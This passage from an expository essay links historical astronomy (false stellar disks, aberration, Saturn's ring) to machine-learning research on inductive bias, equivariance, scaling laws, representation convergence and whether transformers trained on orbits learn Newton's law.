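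Changing the width of the telescope's opening also distinguishes a real disk from a false one, because only the false one grows when someone covers part of the lens. In 1828 John Herschel described how a bright star looked like a planet through an opening only an inch or half an inch wide. George Airy published the full theory in 1835, including the reason bright stars look wider. Riccioli could have tried the same experiment in 1651, but the optics of his day gave him little reason to. Similarly, a world model trained on the view through a single telescope could predict every future image correctly whether it represented the disks as part of the stars or as an effect of the lens, just as Yuan and Liu's learner could predict its readings without determining how sensitive its sensor was.

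The first direct evidence that the Earth moves came from a search for parallax that found something else. In the 1720s James Bradley discovered that the star Gamma Draconis moves about 20 arcseconds to either side of its average position each year, but three months out of step with what parallax would produce. He realised that the Earth's motion changes the direction from which starlight seems to come, just as vertical rain seems to slant towards someone who runs through it. The largest shift depends on the speed of the Earth and the speed of light:

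30 km/s ÷ 300,000 km/s = 10⁻⁴ radians ≈ 21 arcseconds

This effect, called aberration, has the same maximum for every star, near or far. A follower of Tycho would have had to suppose that all the stars make matching yearly movements for no apparent reason. Bradley also concluded that the star's parallax was less than about one arcsecond.

In 1838, Friedrich Bessel finally measured a stellar parallax by comparing the star 61 Cygni with two fainter stars near it, much as Galileo had recommended. The parallax was 0.31 arcseconds, which put the star about 660,000 times as far away as the Sun. To someone who believed the disks were real, this result would have made the size objection even stronger. A disk 5 arcseconds wide at that distance would be about 16 times (5/0.31) as wide as the distance from the Earth to the Sun, or roughly 1,700 times as wide as the Sun. Bessel's measurement gives a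 sensible size for the star only if one knows that the telescope produced the disk.

By then astronomers had long stopped arguing about whether the Earth moves. Most had accepted that it does because Newton's theory of gravity explained why a light Earth should circle a heavy Sun. His account of the forces between these bodies let astronomers choose between Copernicus's system and Tycho's, which they could not do from the planets' relative positions alone.

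Historians still disagree about how strong the case against Copernicus was in Riccioli's time. Graney's 2015 book *Setting aside all authority* argues, according to the Vatican Observatory's summary of the same name, that the scientific case grew stronger until at least the middle of the seventeenth century. Post (2016), in *Riccioli Revisited*, agrees that Riccioli's conclusion was reasonable given what people knew, and notes that he discussed 49 arguments for Copernicus and 77 against. Finocchiaro (2017), in *Reply to Chris Graney, Letter to the Editor*, accuses Graney of replacing the myth that only dogmatism and religion held Copernicus's theory back with the opposite myth that science clearly favoured a motionless Earth until the second half of the century. Graney (2021), in *Galileo, a Model of Rational Thinking?*, says that a later book by Finocchiaro overlooks technical details of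 the science.

Counting the arguments on each side will not resolve this, because some deserve more weight than others. The size objection also depended on how implausible people found giant stars, and some stars are in fact hundreds of times as wide as the Sun. Even so, the objection was false, and Riccioli's careful measurements supported it better than Tycho had been able to. Telescope observations had refuted Ptolemy's system, but more careful measurements with telescopes made this error more convincing.

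### Saturn's ring

Astronomers took far longer to agree about Saturn than about Jupiter's moons, even though no theory of the universe depended on Saturn's shape. In July 1610 Galileo saw Saturn as three bodies in a row, the largest in the middle. The Jesuits in Rome, who had worse telescopes, saw an oval. Galileo blamed such reports on poor instruments or poor eyesight, and in May 1612 he assured a correspondent that Saturn would never change. Later that year he looked again and saw a single round disk. He wondered whether Saturn had devoured his children, as in the myth, or whether his lenses had produced false images all along.

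Over the next four decades, observers described Saturn in sharply different ways, sometimes with round companions and sometimes with handles. Van Helden (2004) points out that several of them drew what we would recognise as a planet with a ring. Their telescopes were good enough to show the ring, but the observers did not recognise it because they had the wrong model in mind.

The Dutch scientist Christiaan Huygens solved the puzzle in the winter of 1655–56, when the ring was edge-on and invisible. He had built a better telescope and discovered a moon that orbits Saturn every 16 days. Astronomers in England and Danzig had already seen this moon but had taken it for a star. *Christiaan Huygens' article on Saturn's Ring*, translated from his 1659 book, describes how the moon led him to the ring. He had noticed that moons and planets take less time to orbit the closer they are to the central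 body, and that the central body itself rotates in even less time. Whatever was sticking out from Saturn's sides therefore had to go around in much less than 16 days.

But in 1655 the two arms had looked the same day after day. Separate objects would have moved in front of the planet or behind it. Huygens reasoned that the arms could keep looking the same only if they were parts of something that surrounded Saturn evenly. He also noticed that they were tilted by more than 20 degrees to the ecliptic, the Sun's yearly path across the sky. A flat ring that kept this tilt would look from Earth like a broad ellipse in some years, a narrow one in others, and occasionally a line.

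Huygens relied on René Descartes's idea that a whirling fluid carries the planets around, and Van Helden thinks Huygens's reasoning might have been impossible before Descartes. The fluid does not exist, so a false theory helped Huygens reach a true conclusion. He also got some details wrong. For instance, he believed the ring was solid.

Other explanations still had supporters. Museo Galileo's *Saturn's system* says the Jesuit Honoré Fabri proposed that two dark moons and two bright ones moved beyond Saturn, and that their changing positions produced the strange shapes. Huygens then pointed out that the outlines of the handles were elliptical rather than circular, and he challenged Fabri to find the periods of the four moons, according to a 1974 article by Van Helden quoted in History of Information's *Huygens Publishes his Discovery of Saturn's Ring*.

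In the summer of 1660 the Accademia del Cimento, a scientific society in Florence, built a small model of Saturn with a ring. Its members looked at the model from about 75 metres away through two telescopes of different quality. At some angles the parts of the ring nearest the planet became too thin for the weaker telescope to show, so the ring looked like a separate body on each side. A ring could therefore explain the three bodies Galileo saw as well as the later drawings. Astronomers had fully accepted the ring by about 1670, after several corrections to Huygens's theory.

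The same kind of test could have shown that the disks of the stars were false. A pinhole a tenth of a millimetre wide, with sunlight shining through it, is less than 0.3 arcseconds across when seen from 75 metres away. A telescope with a 2-centimetre opening would still have shown it as a disk several arcseconds wide, and anyone could have checked its true size by measuring the pinhole.

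## Whether larger datasets make built-in structure unnecessary

Machine learning researchers can test whether enough data make built-in structure unnecessary by training two networks on the same data, one with more structure built in than the other. If the structure is unnecessary, the network with less of it should catch up as the dataset grows. This has happened with photographs, but the results with molecules and colliding objects are mixed.

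### Photographs

A convolutional network uses the same filter everywhere, which gives it translation symmetry. It also assumes locality, since each unit responds only to a small neighbourhood of the picture. A vision transformer assumes much less. It cuts the picture into square patches, often 16 pixels wide, and treats them like the words of a sentence. Any patch can influence any other from the first layer on, and the network has to learn from data which patches are neighbours.

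Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) introduced this design in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. Transformers trained on 1.3 million labelled photographs scored a few percentage points below convolutional networks of similar size. With 303 million photographs, their best transformer reached 88.6% on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, against 87.5% for a leading convolutional network trained on the same collection, and it used about a quarter of the computing power. When both kinds were trained on random subsets of the large collection, a small transformer did much worse than a comparable convolutional network on 9 million images, but better on 90 million or more. The researchers concluded that "large scale training trumps inductive bias".

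The transformers had learned part of the structure that convolution builds in. They had similar internal codes for neighbouring patches and related codes for patches in the same row or column, and some units in the early layers attended only to nearby patches. Photographs have local structure, so a network flexible enough to represent that structure could learn it.

The convolutional networks tested had an older design, so the experiment did not show that convolution holds a network back. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) found that well-designed convolutional networks did at least as well as transformers of similar size when both were trained on a large dataset. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), Smith, Brock and colleagues trained convolutional networks on about 4 billion labelled images, using up to 110,000 hours of computing on Google's TPU-v4 chips, and reached 90.4%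 accuracy on ImageNet. Transformers had scored between 90.2% and 90.45% after training that would have taken an estimated 120,000 to 280,000 hours on the same chips.

At this scale, convolution was neither necessary nor harmful. Smith and colleagues conclude that the amount of data and computation matters more than the choice between sensible designs. But locality and translation symmetry nearly hold in photographs, so assuming them was unlikely to do harm. All these networks also learned from human-supplied labels, and their scores measure how often they identify the right object, not whether they can predict how it would move.

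Recent results mostly agree. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (2026) measures how closely networks' responses to images match activity in the brain's visual areas. With little training data, architecture made a large difference, and a convolutional network modelled on the brain did far better than transformers. With more data, the gaps narrowed and some transformers overtook it. In *Pretraining and Distillation Matter More Than Architecture Family for Label-Free Single-Cell Classification* (2026), a convolutional network and a transformer trained from scratch on microscope images scored 88% and 87.8%. Pretraining on other images mattered more, allowing a small convolutional network to beat a much larger one trained from scratch.

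### A head start or a faster rate

Physical data offer a stricter test, because physicists know some of their symmetries exactly. If you rotate a molecule, the forces on its atoms rotate with it. A network f is equivariant if it respects such a symmetry for every input x and every rotation g:

f(g·x) = g·f(x)

Designers can build rotational symmetry into the architecture, or they can use data augmentation, training an ordinary network on rotated copies of each example so that it learns the symmetry approximately.

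To compare the two, researchers measure how the error L falls as the computing power C spent on training grows. It often follows a power law:

L = F / C^γ

Structure that lowers F but leaves the exponent γ alone reduces error by the same factor at every amount of computing. If γ is 0.25 and the structured network has half the error of the plain one, the plain network can match it by using 16 times as much computing. Structure that raises γ makes error fall faster as computing increases. If it raises γ from 0.25 to 0.5, then 10,000 times as much computing cuts the plain network's error by a factor of 10 and the structured network's by a factor of 100, so the plain network falls further behind as both grow.

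In *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) simulated 400,000 scenes in which three to ten solid objects fall and collide. They trained ordinary transformers and equivariant ones, which have spatial symmetries built in, to predict where every part of every object would be one step later. The equivariant transformer had about half the error of the ordinary one at every budget from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. Error fell as a power of the computing used, with exponents of 0.24 for the equivariant transformer and 0.27 for the ordinary one, too close to tell apart given the uncertainty. At the ordinary transformer's exponent, halving the error takes about 13 times as much computing.

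Brehmer and colleagues also varied the number of distinct examples while keeping the amount of computation fixed. With few examples, the equivariant network performed much better than the ordinary one. Augmentation closed this gap when the ordinary network went through the examples thousands of times. So data could replace the built-in symmetry, but people had made the extra data by applying that symmetry to the examples.

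The ordinary transformer also had plenty of built-in structure. Both networks moved each object as a rigid whole, because early trials without this rule did substantially worse, and both ignored the order in which the parts of a scene were listed. The largest training run was also about a million times smaller than those of the biggest language models of the time.

A built-in symmetry helps only if it holds. A falling cup does not behave the same way in every orientation, because gravity acts in one direction. Brehmer and colleagues therefore gave the network the direction of gravity as an input that rotates with the scene. Without that input, the model would be misspecified, because turning a scene on its side would have to turn the prediction on its side, and the network could never learn that cups fall towards the floor.

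Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) found a change of rate in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*. They trained four kinds of network on up to 34 million arrangements of atoms to predict energies and forces. The last column of this table follows from their exponents:

| Network | How it treats rotation | Exponent γ | Fall in error with 1,000 times the computing |
|---|---|---|---|
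| Unconstrained | Nothing built in | 0.14 | 2.7-fold |
| EGNN | Uses vectors that turn with the molecule | 0.17 | 3.3-fold |
| GemNet-OC | Uses distances and angles, which rotation leaves alone | 0.26 | 5.8-fold |
| eSEN | Uses more detailed quantities that turn with the molecule | 0.40 | 16-fold |

They conclude that designers should not leave a model to discover symmetries on its own, especially at large scale, which is the opposite of Sutton's advice. Augmenting the data with rotated copies did not help the unconstrained network catch up. When they trained it on 1% of the data for 100 rounds, the copies prevented overfitting, but its exponent stayed at 0.14. Adding a penalty for breaking the symmetry didn't improve the exponent either.

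The four networks differ in more than symmetry. GemNet-OC considers four atoms at a time, which may help regardless of how it handles rotation. A comparison between versions of eSEN is better controlled, and there allowing more detailed geometric quantities also raised the exponent, though it also lets the network represent more. Each network had to fit on a single graphics processor, so nobody knows whether the gap would keep growing at industrial scale.

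Exponents are also easy to misjudge. If some error is unavoidable, the curve flattens towards a floor, and a fit that ignores the floor gives the wrong slope. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) shows that for one family of language models, this mistake changes the exponent by a factor of nearly two. It probably does not explain Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's result. Their exponents differ by a factor of nearly three, and in a separate fit that allowed for a floor, the estimated floor was close to zero for all four networks.

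*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) proposes instead that details of architecture and data change F but never γ. Its argument relies on softmax, the function language models use to turn scores into probabilities, and on targets with few plausible answers, so it may not apply to a network that outputs forces. The make-up of the data may also matter, since *Towards Engineering Scaling Laws with Pretraining Data Composition* (2026) reports that it shifted the exponents for models of particle physics. Whether structure gives a head start or a faster rate therefore seems to depend on the problem, and the two best experiments used different problems and different kinds of network.

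### AlphaFold 3 and plain transformers

AlphaFold 3, DeepMind's successor to AlphaFold 2, is the best-known system whose designers removed built-in symmetry. AlphaFold 2 described each amino acid by a local frame of reference and the angles of its side chain. AlphaFold 3 uses plain atom coordinates, starting with randomly scattered atoms and moving them step by step to their predicted positions. Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) report in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* that the network did not need to be equivariant to rotation or translation. They also dropped the training penalties for chemically implausible shapes. AlphaFold 3 predicted proteins and their complexes more accurately than its predecessor, and also handled DNA, RNA and drug-like molecules.

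AlphaFold 3 removed built-in symmetry, but its designers changed many other things at the same time, so we can't tell from its success how much that symmetry matters. They mainly wanted a simpler network that could accept any kind of molecule, and they had noticed that simplifying the corresponding part of AlphaFold 2 reduced accuracy only slightly. They still used the data to teach the network the symmetry, by randomly rotating and shifting the training structures.

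AlphaFold 3 made some errors that stricter built-in geometry might have prevented. In a test on 428 proteins with small molecules attached, 4.4% of its predictions got a molecule's handedness wrong, giving the mirror image of part of it. It made these mistakes even though it received reference structures with the correct handedness and the designers penalised such errors when choosing among its predictions. Atoms sometimes overlapped. The network also invented ordered structure in parts of proteins that have no fixed shape. To reduce this, the designers added to its training data predictions from an earlier AlphaFold, which had more built-in structure and showed such regions as long loose loops.

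Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner comparison in *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*. They trained a plain billion-parameter transformer on 4 million molecular structures and compared it with a 6-million-parameter version of eSEN trained on the same data with about the same computing power. The transformer's average error was lower for energies (118 against 130 thousandths of an electronvolt) but about 40% higher for forces. It also ran faster, because current chips suit transformers.

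The transformer also learned some physics. In its early layers, the influence of one atom on another fell roughly with the square of the distance, and it faded at about the range that designers of other networks set by hand. To check such patterns against a known answer, Kreiman and colleagues invented three worlds in which the energy of a pair of atoms is 1/r^α, with α equal to 1, 2 or 4. With little data, the exponent they read from the network's attention was wrong but increased with the true one. It moved closer to the true value as the data and the network grew. This is good evidence that data can replace built-in laws, although the network received exact atomic positions and the true energy of every structure, which no camera supplies.

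The transformer learned the symmetry only approximately. Kreiman and colleagues compared the forces it predicted for a rotated molecule with the rotated forces for the original one. The average cosine of the angle between them was above 0.99, which allows an average discrepancy of up to about 8 degrees. The training data also included rotated copies. In a simulation that used a version trained to predict forces directly, the total energy drifted. The total energy stayed steady after the team retrained the transformer to calculate forces from the slope of the energy, a rule taken from physics.

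Even a plain transformer has preferences among symmetries. Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, trained small ones to classify clouds of points that they had rotated, shifted, enlarged or distorted. The transformers needed few examples to learn to ignore changes that preserve angles, such as rotation. They struggled to ignore stretching and shearing, even with many examples. Part of the reason is that transformers compare points by multiplying their coordinates and adding up the results, and for a rotation R

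(Rx)·(Ry) = x·y

so an important quantity in the calculation can stay the same when the object turns. Transformers may do well on molecules partly because their own inductive bias happens to suit rotation.

Other experiments make it hard to state a general rule for designers. In *Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate* (2026), a network trained on transformed copies of the data failed at a task that an equivariant network solved, but matched it once the researchers also averaged its answers over transformed copies of each test case. *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* (2025) found that a transformer improved faster with scale when its training objective rewarded symmetry in its internal representations than when it was only trained on rotated copies. *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026), a tutorial, notes that some researchers suspect exact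 symmetry slows improvement on large datasets, and calls for more side-by-side tests.

### A child's head camera

In *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases* (2024), Emin Orhan and Brenden Lake tested what neural networks could learn from a child's own view. They trained the networks, without labels, on 200 hours of video from a head camera that one child wore at intervals over about two years. On average, the best networks reached about 70% of the performance of a strong network trained on ImageNet. The networks learned broad categories and could roughly locate objects. Those trained to fill in hidden parts of a picture got outlines and colours about right but not fine details. Footage from two other children gave similar results.

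The experiment counts against the idea that a learner must start with a concept of objects before it can sort what it sees. But it used only 200 hours of video, an eightieth of the 16,000 waking hours in LeCun's calculation, so it does not show what a full childhood of video would teach. The networks' training method, DINO, also builds in the assumption that part of a frame usually shows the same thing as the whole, because it rewards a network for giving similar representations to different crops of the same frame.

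At 25 frames a second, 200 hours of video contain 18 million frames, many more than ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs. Networks trained on the photographs still learned to recognise objects better, because an hour of video from one living room has less variety than the same number of pictures from the internet. *The BabyView dataset* (2024), by Bria Long and colleagues, reports a similar result with 493 hours of sharper video from many children. Networks improved with more of this video but still did worse than networks trained on curated datasets, especially at visual tasks.

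Orhan is more optimistic about scale. In a 2023 study, he trained transformers on up to 5,000 hours of similar video, mostly filmed from a person's viewpoint, and increased network size and image resolution together. By extrapolating, he estimated that a network with 2.5 billion parameters, trained on 20,000 hours of video, could recognise ImageNet's objects about as well as people do. That would be a remarkable result for such general methods, but it would concern only object recognition. Unlike a child, a network trained on recorded video also cannot choose where to look.

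### When different models agree

If networks with different designs and data came to represent the world in the same way, they might be approaching the truth. Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung and colleagues argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when some networks learn from pictures and others from text. The name refers to Plato's idea that the things we perceive are only shadows of ideal forms.

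To measure agreement, they take about a thousand pictures with captions, give the pictures to a vision model and the captions to a language model, and look up the ten nearest neighbours of each item in each model's representation. If N_A(i) and N_B(i) are the two sets of k neighbours for item i, the score is

m = average over i of |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

For example, the vision model might place a photograph of a spaniel near ten other pictures, and the language model might place the photograph's caption near the captions of six of them. The score for the photograph is then 0.6. Unrelated models would share about one neighbour in a hundred by chance. Huh and colleagues found that better language models agreed more with vision models, but the highest score was only about 0.16. They acknowledge that it is unclear whether this is strong agreement.

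Their theory explains what the models might be converging on. Under idealised conditions, a network that learns which observations a and b tend to occur together will represent their similarity as

K(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + constant

If every picture and every caption corresponded to exactly one event in the world, pictures and captions would have the same pattern of co-occurrence, and both networks would learn it. Huh and colleagues admit that this correspondence fails in practice. No caption conveys everything in a photograph, and some sentences describe things nobody can photograph.

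Even perfect convergence of this kind would not identify causes. The treatment helps in only one of the two imaginary hospitals, but their records are identical and so have the same K. Two networks could therefore match perfectly on those records without either showing whether the treatment works.

Agreement can also come from shared data. If photographers usually take pictures of cows in fields and writers usually mention fields when describing cows, a vision model and a language model may both place cows close to grass. They would agree because people choose similar scenes to photograph and write about, not because cows are always near grass. Shared inductive bias can have the same effect, since most large models are now transformers trained with similar optimisers. Similarly, astronomers agreed about the false disks of the stars because they all used small telescopes. Huh and colleagues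 recognise part of the problem, noting that researchers may be steering AI towards human ways of representing things and that the available hardware favours certain designs.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) show in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that some scores used to measure similarity between networks rise just because the networks become wider or deeper. A deeper network, for example, has more layers to compare, so the best match among many pairs of layers will be higher by chance. They corrected for this by measuring how high the scores came out after shuffling the items so that pictures no longer matched their captions. After the correction, most of the convergence in measures of overall structure disappeared. Picture and text models still placed the same items near each other, but at different distances.

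*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) confirms that newer, more capable language models still agree more with vision models, provided the captions are clean and informative. But a vision model and a language model agree much less than two models of the same kind. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that the agreement score depends on which items researchers compare as well as on the models. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects on philosophical grounds that a correlation between two models does not establish what either represents, and suggests studying how models use their representations in tasks.

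The evidence supports a modest form of convergence, in which capable models increasingly group the same things together. According to *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026), it is mostly unknown whether models also converge on what happens after an action. A useful test would be to train models of different designs on non-overlapping data from a simulated world whose rules the researchers know. The researchers could then add the same misleading pattern to both datasets, for instance by always showing heavy objects in red, and see whether the models agreed on the truth or on the error.

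### Equal scores and different models

Alexander D'Amour, Katherine Heller and colleagues found that networks with the same design can behave differently even when trained on the same data. Their *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere.

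They explain the problem with the standard model of an epidemic. Suppose each infected person infects β others a day at the start, and a fraction r of infected people recover each day. Early on, the number of infected people grows at the rate β − r. If β is 0.3 and r is 0.1, the rate is 0.2 a day, and it is also 0.2 if β is 0.4 and r is 0.2. Both versions fit the first weeks equally well. But the share of the population infected at the peak is

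1 − (1 + ln R)/R, where R = β/r

which gives 30% in one case and 15% in the other. More early data from the same town would not help, but knowing how long people stay ill would.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image-recognition network on ImageNet, changing only the random numbers used in training. The copies had almost the same accuracy on ordinary photographs held back from training, but differed far more on pixelated ones. Networks first trained on about 300 million images did better on altered photographs on average, but their accuracy still varied more on those than on ordinary ones. Networks that detect eye disease from photographs of the retina had a similar problem. Those with equal scores on familiar types of camera performed differently on a type absent from their training data.

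These findings are compatible with the agreement that Huh and colleagues measured. Networks can place the same ordinary photographs close together and still respond differently to a change of camera, because training on ordinary photographs did not determine that response. A builder with several networks that score equally can use their disagreements to choose what data to collect. If ten copies of a robot's world model predict the same future for a full cup and ten different futures for a cracked one, a few recordings of cracked cups will improve the model more than another thousand hours of intact ones. But if the copies share a mistaken assumption, they may all make the same wrong prediction, and comparing them will not reveal the error.

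## Whether models trained on orbits find the law of gravity

Planetary orbits make a good test of whether a network that predicts well has learned the right theory, because two theories predict the same orbits. In 1609 Johannes Kepler described each planet's path as an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later derived those ellipses from his law of gravity, F = Gm₁m₂/r², which also accounts for tides, comets and falling objects. A network could predict orbits with either theory, but Newton's would be far more useful on a different problem.

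In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals. They divided each axis of their map, which ran from −50 to 50 astronomical units (AU, the distance from the Earth to the Sun), into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a token, like a word in a sentence. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 20 billion tokens to predict the next token.

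The network's predictions for new systems had an R² above 0.9999, meaning they accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the quantity predicted. Even a hundred steps ahead, their squared error was about a thousandth of that from guessing that the planet stayed still.

### The inductive bias probe

Vafa and colleagues then tested how the network generalised on new tasks. In Newton's theory, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies make up a state, which determines everything that happens next. A network that had organised what it learned around this state should easily pick up other quantities that depend on it. The inductive bias probe checks this in four steps:

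1. Work out the state that the theory assigns to each input.
2. Make 100 small datasets of 100 examples each, in which the output is a simple function of the state.
3. Fine-tune a separate copy of the trained network on each dataset, which means continuing its training briefly on the new task.
4. Run all 100 copies on the same new inputs, and compare their answers with those of a learner that receives the true state.

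The probe does not count correct answers, because 100 examples leave many reasonable ways to generalise. It measures whether the copies treat inputs with similar states similarly. For orbits, the measure for two inputs x and x′ is

I(x, x′) = −average over D of [m_D(x) − m_D(x′)]²

where m_D is the copy fine-tuned on dataset D.

A simpler experiment in the same paper shows the idea. A marker starts at position 1 on a line of five positions. The moves "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both take it to position 2. If a made-up task labels each position 0 or 1 at random, a network that keeps track of the position should give these two sequences matching labels in every copy. It should give sequences that end at different positions different labels in at least some copies.

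The orbit network did badly on the probe. Its copies often gave similar answers for orbits with very different states, and different answers for orbits with nearly the same state.

Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the network to predict the force on each planet in our own solar system, supplying the true force at 1% of the points. Its predictions for the other points were poor. They then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of other systems, and used symbolic regression, a program that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, on its predictions for five random samples of systems:

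| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| Newton's law | m₁m₂/r² |
| 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] × 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the five formulas do not contain the distance r. The search could combine only a few operations, including sines and cosines, so we shouldn't conclude that the network computes these particular formulas. But they do show that its predictions followed no simple law. When a basic nearest-neighbour method received the true state instead, symbolic regression recovered Newton's law from all five samples.

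That comparison is a little unfair, because the nearest-neighbour method received the masses. A planet's own mass hardly affects its orbit, so a network that sees only positions has almost no way to infer it. The team reduced this difficulty by including two true force values from each test system in the fine-tuning data. The failure in our own solar system is more informative. For that test, the team scaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1, which removes the masses, but the network still could not predict how the force changed with the planet's position.

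Tests on the board game Othello gave a similar result. A transformer trained on 20 million games chose a legal move 99.9% of the time. But it scored 0.70 out of 1 on the part of the probe that checks whether different move sequences leading to the same board get the same answer, no better than a transformer that had not been trained on any games. Networks fine-tuned to reconstruct the board often produced a wrong board that allowed exactly the same next moves. Their original training had rewarded predicting legal moves, and many different boards allow the same ones.

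Even so, the Othello training helped the transformer on new tasks, raising its accuracy from 75% to 96% at judging which colour had more tiles. A low score on the probe therefore doesn't mean that a network has learned nothing about the state.

Three language models from 2025 also did badly when Vafa and colleagues gave them a planet's positions and ten force values without telling them that the values were forces. Much stronger models have appeared since.

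### Ellipses or forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for the cause of the failure, starting with the bins. Each of the 7,000 bins on an axis starts training with its own random list of numbers, called an embedding. The embeddings of neighbouring bins are at first as unrelated as those of two random words, so the network has to learn from data that the bins are close together.

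It had learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues took the released network and looked for the weighted sum of each bin's embedding that best matched its true position. The best match had an R² of about 0.86 on both axes. Counting all bins equally, that corresponds to a typical error of

√(1 − 0.86) × 100/√12 ≈ 11 AU

which is more than the distance from the Sun to Saturn. They argue that a network with such a poor map cannot calculate distances, let alone a force that depends on distance. But its predictions were far more accurate than 11 AU, so it must have recovered positions in some other way, perhaps in later layers. The poor map probably made the force law harder to learn, but it does not prove that the network could not have learned it.

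To see what would improve the map, the team trained small transformers on simple waves in one dimension. If D is the number of training tokens and V the number of bins, then

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × D^(−1.15) × V^1.33

By this formula, ten times as much data reduces the unexplained share by a factor of 14. Doubling the number of bins makes it 2.5 times as large, which takes about 2.2 times as much data to offset. But the team fitted the formula to runs with at most about 100,000 tokens and 1,024 bins. With 7,000 bins and up to 100 million tokens, progress slowed markedly. For the 20 billion tokens of the original experiment, the formula gives an unexplained share of about one ten-millionth, whereas the actual share was 0.14. Orbits are more complicated than waves, but a gap that large suggests that the formula does not hold at that scale.

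Using fewer bins helped much more than using more data, but it also made positions coarser. With 128 bins across 100 AU, each bin would be 0.78 AU wide, too wide to track the Earth's orbit accurately. Liu and colleagues therefore dropped the bins and gave the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers, so nearby positions had similar inputs from the start.

Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that bins worked better. The trouble is that the network predicts each new position from its own earlier predictions, so small errors build up until the planet falls into the star or flies away. Bins limit the damage by rounding each prediction to one of a fixed set of values. Liu and colleagues dealt with it by adding random noise to the past positions during training while keeping the correct next position as the target:

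L = Σ ‖rᵢ₊₁ − f(rᵢ + σεᵢ, …, r₀ + σε₀)‖²

Here f is the network, each ε is random noise and σ sets its size. With moderate noise, continuous coordinates gave better predictions than bins for every dataset size tested.

The network still did not represent forces precisely until the team shortened its context, the number of past positions it can use. For a short time step Δt, Newton's mechanics gives

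r_next ≈ 2r_now − r_before + aΔt²

where a is the planet's acceleration. A network that sees only the last two positions already has everything on the right except the acceleration, which in this dataset always points towards the star with strength 1/r². To predict well, it has to work out something equivalent to the force. A network that sees 100 positions can instead fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve.

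The team checked which of the two had happened with linear probes, which test whether a weighted sum of a network's internal values matches some quantity. The table gives the best R² they found:

| Quantity | Context of 2 positions | Context of 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Force | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Size, shape and direction of the ellipse | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network with the longer context also made better predictions, because noise in a few positions matters less to an ellipse fitted to many.

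In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Liu argues that the ellipse model is a legitimate world model. People can predict where a ball will land without solving Newton's equations. The orbits in both experiments also provided no evidence favoring a force model over an ellipse model. Vafa and colleagues left out the planets' pull on each other and calculated every position from Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's place on its ellipse at any time. In a universe with only such orbits, a model that fits ellipses would match every observation. Like Yuan and Liu's two laws that share a circular orbit, the ellipse and force models make different predictions only in situations that the data did not include.

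A context of two positions suits the second experiment better than the first because every star in Liu and colleagues' dataset has the same mass. In the original data, the heaviest stars had ten times the mass of the lightest, and two positions do not reveal how strongly a star pulls. A network would need at least a third position to calculate how sharply the path bends.

### Whether fine-tuning destroys what it tests

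Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, have a different objection to the original experiment. Fine-tuning changes a network's weights, so it may destroy the knowledge that researchers are trying to find. They repeated the orbit experiment but froze the trained network and fitted only a linear probe to its internal values, using the same weights for the probe at every time step. They then tested how well it predicted forces on 50 sets of orbits from outside the training range:

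| Method | Correlation with the true force | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw positions | 0.45 | 65% |
| Linear probe on the frozen network | 0.91 | 25% |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 | 45% |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 | 82% |

The low score for the raw positions shows that the network had done much of the computation needed to turn positions into forces. In a separate test on a simulated giant star, a frozen probe for internal energy also reached a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.25 from the raw inputs.

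Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. One network in the study had failed to learn the dynamics of a simulated supernova, and the frozen probe's average error was 140%. Fine-tuning reduced the error to 18%, presumably by teaching the network the answer during the test.

Internò and colleagues blame the narrow fine-tuning data for the orbit result. In their reproduction of that data, every star had the same mass, so the network could reduce its error without tracking everything it had needed before. After fine-tuning, speed and distance from the star were harder to find in its later layers, while mass was as easy to find as before. They call this erasure, but the correlations for speed and distance fell by only about 0.15.

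Narrow data could help explain the failure in our own solar system, which has only one star. It explains the five strange formulas less convincingly because, according to Vafa and colleagues, the fine-tuning data for those came from thousands of systems whose stars varied in mass as widely as those in the original training data.

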